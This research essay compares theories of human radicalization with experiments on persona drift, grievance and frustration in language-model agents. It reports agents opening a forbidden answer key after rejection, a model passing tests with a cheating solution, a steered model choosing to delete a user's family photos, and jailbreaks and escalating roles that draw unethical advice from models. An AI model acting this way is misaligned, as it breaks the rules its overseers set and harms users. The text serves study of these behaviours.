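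McCauley and Moskalenko point out that Sageman describes people who joined a militant group through family or friends and adopted its ideology only afterward. The staircase model predicts the reverse order, with people coming to justify terrorism on the third floor before joining on the fourth. A few such cases are enough to refute a strict sequence, though they don't show how often people depart from it.

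In the comparison of 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent radicals, the radicals were more likely than the terrorists to have taken part in political protest. This seems to count against a gradual route from legal activism to violence, but it also fits the staircase model, because Moghaddam would expect people who find a legitimate outlet to stop climbing.

In *The Radicalization Puzzle*, Hafez and Mullins (2015) find no evidence that radicalization is an orderly process and compare it to a jigsaw puzzle instead. The pieces are grievances, personal networks, ideologies, and settings that support extremism, such as prisons or training camps. Hafez and Mullins still accept that radicalization is usually gradual and that people rarely go from inaction to violence without a series of commitments in between. Lygre draws an analogy to a well-known problem from the psychology of problem-solving, in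 which a doctor destroys a tumor without harming healthy tissue by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. If the causes of terrorism combine like those rays, their effect depends on how many meet in one person and may not depend on their order.

The best evidence for stages comes from researchers who recorded the order of events in real cases. *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, Campion and colleagues, 2016) used the police department's four stages to list behaviors that outsiders can observe. It coded the order of these behaviors for 68 Americans convicted of al-Qaeda-inspired terrorism offenses, and concluded that the model was an effective tool. *Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, Libretti and colleagues, 2018) examined 135 biographies and found a limited number of highly scripted pathways.

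These results are good evidence that radicalization has some pattern. They are weaker evidence for a staircase, because they show several pathways rather than one sequence, and because the coders were looking for signs of four phases that the researchers had chosen in advance. Both samples also included only offenders, so we can't tell from them how many other people showed the same early signs and went no further.

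Part of the order in any sequence of stages follows from how the stages are defined. Bouhana and Gill, in *The multifinality of vulnerability indicators in lone-actor terrorism*, use sequence analysis, which estimates which events tend to follow which, to trace lone attackers through radicalization, planning and attack. A planned attack has to come after the planning, whatever the attacker's psychology.

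Moghaddam later helped write a looser model. *Terrorism, Radicalization and De-radicalization* (Doosje, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes only three phases: sensitivity to radical ideas, group membership, and action. Individual, group and social influences operate in each phase, and people can also become less radical. This model avoids most of the criticism of the staircase, but partly because it rules out less.

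### What a staircase would look like in a conversation

Lygre notes that re-creating the whole climb with human subjects would be impractical and unethical, since the experimenter would have to put them in an unjust society. A conversation with a language model is much easier to re-create, because an experimenter can restart it from any turn, run it hundreds of times, and change one message or rearrange all the messages.

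If drift resembles the staircase, some kinds of message should cause drift only after other kinds have come first, so putting the same messages in a different order should reduce it. Drift should also have thresholds, with the model staying near one level for several turns and then moving quickly to another. Finally, drift should be path-dependent, meaning that the same message has different effects after different histories.

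There is little sign that drift has to follow a set order. The messages that preceded the most drift in the Assistant Axis experiments, such as painful disclosures and demands to describe inner experience, don't form a sequence, and each kind appears to cause drift without the others. In the insider-information conversation that Lu and colleagues recorded, a role assigned in the first message was enough to make Qwen 3 32B give unethical advice, and no instruction has a comparable effect on a person. Taking on a requested role isn't drift, but this case shows that the model can reach a distant state without going through intermediate ones.

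Lu and colleagues name slow escalation by the user as one common source of drift, along with single jailbreaks and conversations that go wrong unintentionally. The success of escalation doesn't show that the order of the steps matters, as it would in a staircase model. A long series of increasingly extreme messages also puts a lot of extreme text into the context, and the amount alone might be enough to cause drift.

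Thresholds are harder to judge because the published curves are averages over many conversations. If ten conversations each drop suddenly by ten points, each at a different turn, the average falls smoothly by one point per turn. To find thresholds, researchers would have to check whether the model's positions within single conversations cluster at a few levels. Lu and colleagues describe some slow declines in single conversations, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B became a distressed user's companion. In a small test by Danilov and colleagues, one model changed at once and the other gradually. Thresholds may therefore be a property of some models rather than of drift in general.

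The staircase model also has to explain why so few people radicalize when so many experience the same conditions. King and Taylor suspect that personality is part of the explanation. Differences between language models might be a parallel to personality, but they can't explain why the same model drifts in one conversation and not in the next, because its weights are identical in both. The variation between conversations must come from the text, or from chance in how the model picks each word.

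### What the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues have the most direct data on whether drift depends on history. They converted 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis and, separately, how far it would be from the previous reply. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far it moved. They conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on where the model was before.

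The low figure for change does not necessarily contradict them. Although the latest message explains little of the movement, the accumulated history may not explain the rest, because a model that carried nothing over from one turn to the next could produce the same figure.

Suppose that the model's position at each turn simply equals a score, m, for the latest user message. The scores have variance σ², and successive scores correlate at φ (phi). The change in position is the latest score minus the previous one. The variance of this change is 2σ²(1 − φ), and its covariance with the latest score is σ²(1 − φ). R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

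R² = [σ²(1 − φ)]² / [σ² × 2σ²(1 − φ)] = (1 − φ)/2

When φ is 0.8, R² is 0.10, which matches the published result. Even if successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain only half of the change, because the change depends equally on the message before it.

This version is too simple because it implies that the latest message explains all of the variation in position. Adding random noise to each reading lowers that share to the observed 53 to 77 percent. It also lowers the correlation between consecutive messages needed to get 0.10 for change, to between 0.47 and 0.64. Consecutive messages on the same topic could easily be that similar.

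A model with substantial carryover can produce the same numbers. Suppose each new position is the average of the previous position and the latest message's score, successive scores correlate at 0.7, and noise makes up about a fifth of the variation in the readings. The latest message then explains 67 percent of the variation in position and 10 percent of the variation in change. The regression therefore can't distinguish a model that carries over half of its previous position from one that carries over nothing.

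The latest message also can't be cleanly separated from the history, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated user had read the conversation and was replying to it. In one of the messages that caused drift, the user accuses the model of "still hedging", which makes sense only if the model has hedged before. Other messages indicate what kind of conversation they come from. A user who describes shaking hands in a pottery class is probably in one of the therapy-like conversations, where the model's position was low anyway. The regression may therefore attribute some of the effect of earlier messages to the latest one.

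Adding the previous position and the earlier messages to the regression would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. The user and the model respond to the same history, so their messages and replies are correlated. Separating them requires an experiment in which the user's message doesn't depend on what came before.

### The same message after different histories

The decisive test is to send the same message after different histories. Because the message doesn't change, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the earlier text.

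Lu and colleagues came close to testing whether the route through a conversation matters when they asked the same harmful questions of models that had begun in different roles. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the model answered, so the result shows only that a model continues to follow such an instruction.

*ContextEcho* is a better approximation, because most of its models answered the same unrelated question differently after a coding session than after filler. But shuffled sessions had about as much effect as real ones, which fits Lygre's converging rays much better than a staircase. This result is not conclusive for radicalization, because the answers were about things like a favorite programming language, and order might matter more when a model moves toward extreme views.

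A fuller test would use at least four kinds of history, all of the same length and all followed by the same message:

- The user's messages become steadily more extreme.
- The same messages appear in random order.
- The user makes only ordinary requests.
- The user makes ordinary requests until the last turn, then sends the most extreme message.

If the escalating and random histories had the same effect, and both had more effect than ordinary requests, the effects of earlier messages would add up regardless of order. A larger effect from the escalating history would support the staircase model. If one extreme message at the end had as much effect as the whole escalation, the language model would be responding mainly to recent text. The escalating and random histories should end with the same few messages. Otherwise the most extreme messages would tend to be closer to the end of the escalating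 history, and a difference might reflect only how recent they were.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the model should write new replies for each history. If it does, the test measures the full effect of changing the order, including the effect of the model's own earlier replies. Inserting the same replies into every history isolates the effect of the order of the user's messages, but some replies will no longer fit the messages they follow.

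Testing for path dependence in the strict sense requires another comparison, between conversations that reached the same state by different routes. One might reach a point on the Assistant Axis through philosophy and the other through painful disclosures. If both then receive the same message and the replies differ, the position on the axis doesn't capture everything in the history that affects the reply. Such a difference seems likely, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but differed in how often they gave harmful answers.

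The conversation with the insider-trading broker suggests the same thing. Qwen's projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for an explanation. It eventually returned to the Assistant's range, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", a state to which the model tends to return. But after the projection had returned, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in only half of the reruns, although the models rarely gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. The earlier conversation therefore seems to have had an effect that the projection no longer showed. This is one conversation and one question, and the original jailbreak was still in the context, so it is only a reason to run the test.

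In the staircase model, a person's choices narrow as he climbs. A person on the upper floors has cut ties with other people and may be in danger if he leaves. Nothing in an ordinary chat closes off a language model's options in that way, and the user can change the subject at any time. The options could still narrow statistically if each in-character reply made another one more likely. Researchers could measure this by making the same practical request after five, ten and twenty turns of drift and counting how often the model goes back to being the Assistant. If drift works like the staircase, the language model should go back less often after more turns.

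With a language model, researchers can also remove an early stage after the model has passed through it. Once the model has drifted, they could delete the first few turns from the context and send the test message. If the model answered normally, the deleted turns had still been sustaining the drift. If it still showed the drift, the later turns, including its own replies, were enough to sustain it. Researchers could also use activation capping to hold the model near the Assistant persona for the opening turns, then stop intervening. If the model later drifted as far as it does without the cap, the early drift was not a necessary step.

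## Grievance and unfair treatment

Even if radicalization has no fixed stages, grievances may help cause it. Moghaddam's staircase model begins with a sense of deprivation, and most rival models include some form of injustice. Some grievances concern outcomes, such as low pay, and others concern procedures, such as a boss who never gives reasons. People usually experience the two together, which makes them hard to study separately. With language models, an experimenter can vary one while holding the other constant.

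### Relative deprivation

Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one deserves compared with others, regardless of how much one has. The idea came from a survey of American military personnel during the Second World War, which King and Taylor describe. The air corps awarded many more promotions than the military police did, yet more of its personnel complained about a lack of promotions. The researchers thought this was because airmen who missed out kept seeing others promoted. Few military police were promoted, so staying at the same rank disappointed them less.

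Psychologists later separated personal relative deprivation (I have less than my colleagues) from group relative deprivation (people like me have less than other people). Personal deprivation tends to go with low self-esteem, depression and delinquency. Group deprivation better predicts collective action and prejudice against other groups. Prosperous people can feel group deprivation, so the theory is consistent with the middle-class backgrounds of many terrorists.

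King and Taylor add that emotion about an injustice, and not only knowledge of it, predicts collective action. They also point out that researchers can't yet use the theory to predict whom people will compare themselves with.

### Procedural justice

People also care about how a decision was made. An employee who misses a promotion under clear, published criteria, for example, gets a bad outcome from a fair procedure. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak and the authority applies its rules consistently, gives reasons, and treats them with respect. People who think an authority's procedures are fair also tend to regard the authority as legitimate.

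### How strongly grievances predict radical views

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combines the results of 127 studies from democratic countries. It separates radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence) from radical intentions (being willing to take part in it). The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

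| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relative deprivation | 0.11 | 0.14 (could be zero) |
| Group relative deprivation | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Procedural justice | −0.08 (could be zero) | no estimate |

The links with attitudes are weak. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation between people, and a taste for thrills and risk has a stronger correlation, at 0.31. The figure for procedural justice comes from only two samples, so it is weak evidence either way. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether deprivation leads to radical views or whether holding radical views makes people quicker to see deprivation.

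Grievances also overlap with one another and with other risk factors. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, put the 12 strongest correlates from the earlier review into the same analysis, using surveys of 10,407 people in 40 countries. Perceived discrimination was one of three factors that remained robustly associated with radical intentions, along with moral justifications for violence and an obsessive commitment to a cause. Group relative deprivation was not among them. Unfair treatment of one's group may therefore matter more than the group's having less, although the two are so closely related that an analysis comparing them is hard to interpret. In most of the countries, the survey also asked about supporters of the governing party, who are not an obvious group in which to study grievance. Among 80 jihadists in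 Spanish prisons, the association with perceived discrimination was about half as strong and may have been zero.

Most people with a grievance never radicalize, and personality may be part of the reason. *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation* finds that the link between group deprivation and violent extremism varied with personality in a nationally representative British survey.

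### The overwork experiment

For *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person text-processing team. Its job was to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

- **Work.** In the light condition, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear, specific feedback. In the grinding condition, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, with no explanation beyond the remark that it still didn't fully meet the rubric.
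- **Pay.** After the task, the agent learned how the team's credits had been shared out. The shares were equal, or unequal because of performance, or unequal because of a coin flip, or skewed toward a system operated by a human.
- **Manner.** The manager was either respectful and collaborative or curt and hierarchical.
- **Threat.** Half the agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced. The rest heard nothing about consequences.

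This makes 32 combinations, or 115 sessions for each if the researchers divided them evenly. Nothing in the instructions was ideological. At the end, every agent used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AI models. Each agent also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

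Grinding work lowered the agents' stated faith in the system, with the largest shift on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the grinding condition from the light one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started as the least progressive of the three models, also became more favorable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies must treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not change on those questions. Pay and treatment by the manager made no big difference in any model, and the researchers do not single out any effect of the threat.

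The average shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The researchers also report it as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. The largest d was −0.6, for Sonnet, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect. If that d corresponds to a shift of 0.3 points, Sonnet's answers typically varied by only about half a point from session to session. People's answers about politics vary much more than that. If they varied by 1.5 points, the same shift would give a d of only −0.2. Much of the standardized effect's size therefore comes from how little the model's answers varied.

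Losing faith in the system is also different from becoming radicalized. In their review, Wolfowicz and colleagues treat low legitimacy as a risk factor for supporting violence (correlation 0.22), not as a form of that support. The survey in the overwork experiment did not cover violence.

### Why unequal pay made little difference

If relative deprivation worked in models as it does in people, unequal pay should have lowered the agents' faith in the system, especially when nothing justified the inequality. The coin flip condition is personal deprivation. The pay that favored a human-operated system is closer to group deprivation, which is more strongly linked to radical views. Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* describes that condition as humans getting paid and AI workers not, which would be a greater injustice than the one the researchers describe.

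The missing effect counts against relative deprivation, but only moderately. The human correlations are small too. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to Cohen's d as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Correlations of 0.11 and 0.16 correspond to d values of about 0.22 and 0.32. With 920 sessions in each pay condition, the experiment was large enough to detect effects of that size across all the models together, but the reported "no big differences" doesn't rule them out.

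The pay conditions were also weak treatments. An agent learned its pay only once, after finishing the task, whereas it faced rejection five or six times. The credits had no evident use, so an agent had little reason to resent getting fewer. And some people would consider a coin flip a fair way to assign unequal pay, since it gives everyone the same chance.

The models probably noticed the unfairness. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini et al., 2026) compared models' first-person judgments about dividing goods with people's judgments in matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did and were also more self-interested, so models with these preferences ought to object to losing credits on a coin flip.

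But judging a division to be unfair is different from becoming aggrieved by it, and in people the emotion is what predicts action. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Most of the models rejected unfair offers more often after the experimenters had induced sadness or disgust, as people do. So an induced emotion can change how a model responds to an unfair share, but relative deprivation also requires the unfair share to produce the emotion, and here the experimenters induced it separately.

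Group deprivation also requires an agent to treat the group's losses as its own. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When agents divided points at no cost to themselves, a group label changed their allocations by a median of about 6 points. When they could keep points for themselves, the effect fell to about 2 points. The paper also tests agents in a setting where one group is richer than the other and agents are free to switch. This would measure group deprivation better than a survey, because an agent could act on its disadvantage.

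### Unfairness, repetition or a role

The effect of unexplained rejection fits procedural justice theory well. The manager turned down adequate work, gave no usable reason and offered no way to appeal. In its note to a future worker, Gemini 3 Pro recommended looking for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" in any new environment. Based on Tyler's research, one would expect a similar response from a person.

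The result for the curt manager is harder to explain with procedural justice. Respect is central to that theory, so rudeness should also have reduced faith in the system. The results therefore support, at most, a narrower claim about reasons and recourse.

Repetition, rather than unfairness, may explain the effect. Of the four factors, only the work clearly mattered, and it was also the only one that made some sessions much longer than others. The tedium of summarizing the same document six times might also have had an effect of its own, even when the manager asked politely. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested which tasks 20 models choose and reports a stable aversion to tedious ones.

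Or the model may have recognized the situation of an exploited worker and written what such a worker would say. One reader of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* argued in a comment that the models had completed a familiar pattern of frustrated workers under bad management, and that human class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence that models lack. This objection is plausible, but it doesn't explain all the results. Exploited workers in stories also tend to have rude bosses, unfair pay and a fear of dismissal, so if the model was responding to signs of exploitation, those should have changed its answers too.

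Further versions of the grinding condition could help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how each explanation predicts attitudes would shift, compared with the original experiment.

| New version | Unfair procedure | Repetition | Worker role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager gives a correct, specific reason for every rejection | Smaller | Same | Probably smaller |
| The agent can contest each rejection and gets a reasoned reply, but still has to revise | Smaller | Same | Probably smaller |
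| The agent summarizes six documents, and the manager accepts each one | None | Same | Small or none |
| A program rejects the work without reasons, and the prompt mentions no workers, manager or pay | Same | Same | Small or none |

All the versions should be about as long as the original. The first three would test whether repetition is enough. Only the last separates unfair procedure from the worker role, and only imperfectly, because people may not hold a checking program to the standards they expect of a manager. The experimenters should also add survey questions unrelated to politics or work, because six rounds of failure might make a model answer everything more gloomily. The drop in faith in the system would then be part of that general shift.

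### What the survey could not measure

The researchers do not claim that the agents are conscious or that their radicalization is equivalent to a person's. They accept that the agents were role-playing in a sense, and suggest that grinding work led the agents to adopt the persona of people who do such work. They also found clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the models knew someone was studying them. The political questionnaire came straight after a strange work task, which was a strong hint that this was a study. Another commenter suspected that this awareness made the models more likely to express Marxist views, but acknowledged that it could have made them less likely to.

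The experiment's most serious limitation is that it measured only stated attitudes. The researchers think that agents that consider a system unfair might shirk or sabotage their tasks, and they plan to test this. Until someone does, the result shows at most that unexplained rejection changes what a model says about fairness. The researchers ran the experiment three times with Sonnet, but nobody else seems to have replicated it.

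The experiment also recorded only what the models wrote, not their activations. Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that showed the largest effect, so Anthropic could track the "angry" and "desperate" vectors through the rejections and try suppressing them. If activation of these vectors rose just as much over six fair and friendly rounds, the case for a grievance would be much weaker.

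### Notes to later agents

Many companies now have their agents write notes for later sessions, and a grievance could survive in those notes even though new conversations otherwise start afresh. The researchers tested this in a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, which they describe as more preliminary. After agents had worked under the various conditions, the researchers asked them to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves in a different setting, covering the most important things they had noticed, learned or realized.

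The notes rarely mentioned politics, but nearly all discussed working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the light version of the job. Those who read notes from overworked agents showed, on average, the same kind of shift in attitudes, even though their own manager had accepted their work quickly and given clear feedback.

The new agents' own sessions were short, so length and tedium can't explain this, and neither can unfair treatment of the new agents themselves. The closest human parallel is secondhand grievance. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe a form of relative deprivation in which someone who may not be deprived identifies with a group that is. The simpler explanation is that phrases such as "no voice" were in the context when the new agents answered the survey, and any text with that vocabulary might have had the same effect.

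To tell these apart, an experimenter could give agents the same note but attribute it to an earlier instance of the same model, another company's model, or a human temp. The first version should have the largest effect if the agents are taking on a predecessor's grievance, while all three should have about the same effect if only the vocabulary matters. Another group could receive a note with the same practical advice but no account of how the manager behaved.

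The follow-up covered only one handover. In practice, an agent that had an easy shift would write a new note, and its successor would read that instead. The grievance might fade after a few pleasant shifts, or each agent might copy the warning forward because it looks like useful advice. Running the chain for ten or twenty handovers would show whether one agent's bad shift can have a lasting effect on agents that never worked under the same conditions.

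## Significance-quest theory and whether a model has a need to matter

Significance-quest theory holds that unfair treatment can lead to violence because it can make people feel that they don't count, rather than because they lose money or opportunities. Relative deprivation, humiliation, rejection and personal failure all lower a person's sense of being respected, and the person then looks for a way to restore it.

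Significance-quest theory is harder to apply to a language model than a theory of grievance is. Hall, Imas and Nguyen's overworked agents could lose faith in the system without wanting anything, but a quest for significance requires a desire to matter, which bad treatment strengthens and respect satisfies.

### Need, narrative and network

*Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the need for significance as the desire for social worth, meaning respect from the people whose opinion one cares about. The paper distinguishes this need from self-esteem, because a suffragette in the 1920s could think well of herself and still have little worth in the eyes of her society. People feel significant when they live up to their group's values, which vary between groups and can include courage, piety, wealth and beauty.

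Kruglanski and colleagues think everyone has this need, but that it is usually in the background. A loss of significance, the threat of one, or an insult to one's group can activate it. So can a chance of glory, which would explain why some people volunteer for violence without any grievance. A 20-year-old Iraqi insurgent told a *Time* reporter that the happiest day of his life was the day he got onto the list of suicide bombers.

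A narrative and a network direct the need to matter, which does not itself favor violence. The narrative is a group's account of which acts earn respect, and the network is the people who endorse it and honor those who live up to it. After the same humiliation, one person might study harder because his friends admire scholars, while another might join a militia because his friends admire fighters. Psychologists call the combination of need, narrative and network the 3N model.

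In *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019) explain that people usually want several things at once, including safety and the company of those they love. These needs hold them back from violence, which may earn them respect but may also get them killed or imprisoned. When the need for significance dominates, it suppresses those other concerns.

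Suppressing other goals differs from wanting significance more. Suppose an attack would gain a man 5 units of significance but lose him 8 units of safety and family life. He stays at home. If humiliation doubles the weight he gives to significance, the gain counts as 10 and he attacks, but he weighs losses as before, so a loss of 11 would still stop him. If humiliation also halves the weight he gives to everything else, a loss of 11 counts as only 5.5 and he attacks anyway. Suppression therefore predicts that people become less sensitive to losses of every kind.

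### How well the evidence supports the theory

Much of the evidence is correlational. Among detained members of a Sri Lankan terrorist organization, for example, those who felt less significant supported violent struggle more. There are also some experiments. In one that Kruglanski and colleagues describe, American students who recalled a humiliation endorsed the more extreme values of their own political side more strongly.

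Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024) combined 42 studies in *Significance Quest*. They found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and weakly with the need for significance, which they treat as the trigger for the quest. The results depended on how researchers measured or manipulated these variables, but not on how they chose participants.

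In *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review of 84 studies, Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues (2024) counted 74 findings that agree with the theory and 29 that do not. The evidence was fairly consistent that people who seek significance or accept a violent narrative hold more extreme views. It was much less consistent on whether losing significance or belonging to a radical network leads to extremism. Some of this inconsistency is compatible with the theory, which holds that loss leads to violence only when the narrative and the network support violence.

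Jasko and colleagues tested that expectation in four surveys of 260 to 379 people each, one in Sri Lanka, one in Morocco and two in Indonesia. They compared people in more and less radical surroundings, usually members and non-members of extremist organizations. In radical surroundings, the quest for significance was more closely linked to support for political violence, especially when people felt that others had humiliated their group. This is the best evidence that the parts of the theory work together. However, people choose which organizations to join, and those who already connected honor with violence may have chosen the radical ones.

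It is less clear that significance is the need that matters. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, combined 248 results from 30,082 people and found almost no overall correlation between psychological needs and extremism (0.02). The correlation was 0.08 for reputation and respect, the closest match to significance, 0.05 for self-actualization, −0.01 for self-esteem and −0.06 for relatedness, and none of the four was clearly different from zero. But people whose needs were satisfied were slightly less extreme (−0.09), while people who strongly desired to satisfy a need were more extreme (0.21). Nearly all of the results concerned attitudes and intentions, and only two concerned behavior.

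Comparing rival needs may never show whether the need for significance drives extremism, because Kruglanski and colleagues count competence and belonging as evidence of significance. If belonging turned out to predict extremism best, they could say that belonging is one way of mattering. This breadth makes the theory difficult to refute.

Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026), in *Socioideology*, revise the theory by combining narrative and network into one factor, since people now often find an ideology and its supporters together online. They give the need for significance the dominant role and expect that as it grows, people will be drawn to violent ideologies in general, including several that contradict one another. Combining the two factors fits the mixed evidence that networks have an independent effect. A dominant need is harder to reconcile with the low association in the meta-analysis,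 unless "need" now means the active quest. So far the revision rests on earlier research and exploratory analysis of a European values survey.

### Whether measures of the quest overlap with extremism

The strong association between the quest for significance and extremism would mean little if the questions used to measure the quest also measured extremism. One questionnaire avoids this problem by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I wish I could be more respected", which mention neither politics nor sacrifice.

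Other measures of the quest for significance are much closer to the extremism it is supposed to explain. Kruglanski and colleagues summarize experiments that treat stronger commitment to one's values as a sign of the quest. If humiliated students endorse more extreme political values, humiliation had an effect, but anger or uncertainty might have produced it rather than a desire for significance. In another experiment, religious participants who felt sexual guilt scored higher on a self-sacrifice scale, which Kruglanski and colleagues interpret as an attempt to restore significance. Wood and Hales include self-sacrifice for a cause among their measures of extremism, so the same kind of answer can count as the motive in one analysis and the result in another.

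A test on language models should avoid this by measuring the desire for recognition separately from extreme views, and before them.

### What would count as a need in a language model

A need to matter would have to be an internal state with four properties:

- Belittling or excluding the model raises it.
- Giving the model respect lowers it.
- It lasts until something satisfies it, even if the conversation moves on.
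- It affects choices on unrelated topics.

Human hunger has all four properties. For example, it persists when someone changes the subject, and almost any food can satisfy it. Kruglanski and colleagues expect the need for significance to be similarly flexible, so people who fail to earn respect in one way will try another. If a model had this need and a user mocked its poetry, it should then try harder to impress people with its knowledge of chemistry.

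Writing a need into an agent's instructions would not show that the model has that need. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) makes this criticism of D2A, an agent system whose desires come from text in its prompt. According to the same paper, the apparent goals in Generative Agents, a better-known system, come from the model's reasoning over stored memories rather than from a persistent need.

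### Experiments that insult and reject models

Insults change a model's activations. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 models with public weights. Their method was much like the one Lu and colleagues used for the Assistant Axis, but they contrasted sentences about injury, grief, humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure with sentences about fear, anger and other things that resemble pain. They then measured 420 short conversations along this direction, in standard deviations from the average conversation. Conversations in which the user gaslit the model scored 0.85, those in which the user repeatedly rejected its work scored 0.72, and those in which the user insulted it or dismissed its personhood each scored 0.64. Neutral conversations scored −0.35, and conversations in which the user was suffering scored −0.60.

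The wording of the insults explains only part of the rise. About half of it disappeared when the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users were berating themselves. Adding the direction artificially also produced something like humiliation. The models responded to neutral prompts about putting away receipts or filling in a form by describing themselves as worthless or as failures, and hardly mentioned bodily pain.

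Messages of praise, compassion and validation scored −0.03 on average, above the neutral conversations. If the direction measured an unmet need for respect, praise should have lowered the score. But the researchers included praise only to check the effect of addressing the model as "you", and none of it followed an insult, so it is still unknown whether respect repairs an earlier loss.

Anthropic's researchers found that during an impossible programming task, activation of the "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose with each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. This looks like a desire being satisfied, but it could have been only a desire to pass the tests, not to earn anyone's respect.

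*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a more general state, to which the same doubt applies. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small model to navigate a text-based maze with rewards and penalties. They identified a direction that seems to track how well things are going for the model relative to its goals, and steering along it changed the model's confidence and how often it backtracked. This state is closer to a sense of progress than to a sense of worth, because the maze contained nobody whose opinion could matter.

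### Whether the effects last and guide choices

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B over several turns and compared these conversations with matched ones without rejection. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, another model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, against 0.33 in the comparison conversations. The rating fell almost to zero after one neutral turn, although nobody had apologized or accepted Gemma's work. Gemma's self-reported negative emotion stayed higher for longer. A need to matter should not disappear when the subject changes, so the rapid fall is evidence against such a need in Gemma, though the self-reports leave some room for doubt.

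In its main tests, *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found strong negative emotion only in Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Microsoft's Phi-4 also expressed more frustration with each rejection, but less intensely.

Some traces of emotion last within a context. Anthropic's researchers told Claude that a marriage was going either well or badly, then gave it the same sentence about an anniversary party. The later layers still differed between the two cases while the model processed the identical words. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that in two small models, a trace of the user's emotion faded over a single reply, with positive emotions fading faster than negative ones. These are traces of someone else's feelings, and they don't show that the model wants anything.

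Developers can add a longer-lasting state outside the language model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a separate emotional variable that was updated each turn rather than recalculated from scratch. The agent recovered gradually from hostile treatment, and its emotional state lagged behind events. A version without this memory showed neither effect. An agent with such a variable could meet the requirement for a lasting state, but that state would come from the added software rather than the language model.

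Rejection also affects what a model does. In Jhaveri and colleagues' tests, Gemma broke rules 65 percent of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Higher internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted more rule-breaking, with each standard deviation multiplying the odds by about 1.3. These results are reasonable evidence for a functional counterpart of frustration.

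It is weak evidence for a need to matter, because reading the answer key is a way to finish the task and earns no respect. The effect also did not appear in an unrelated test of correcting arithmetic. When the researchers raised desperation artificially, rule-breaking fell slightly, by about as much as when they pushed the model in a random direction. Their interventions were small, though, so this result doesn't rule out a causal role for desperation.

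Tagliabue and colleagues tested more directly whether a model seeks relief. They used versions of Qwen 2.5 that had been fine-tuned to stop denying that they feel pain. The models chose between a button that supposedly relieved their pain and one that worked a switch connected to nothing. The 32-billion-parameter version pressed the relief button 56 percent of the time with the pain direction added and 86 percent of the time without it. A state that motivated the model to seek relief should have made it press that button more often.

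When steered, the same model became destructive. Asked to delete either the user's family photos and poems or their spam folder, it chose the photos and poems 94 percent of the time, compared with never without steering. This resembles the weakening of other concerns that significance-quest theory describes, but without a dominant need to replace them. The choice may not reflect a preference, because when the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model often named the harmful one both times. After real insults with no steering, it never chose a harmful button in 560 trials.

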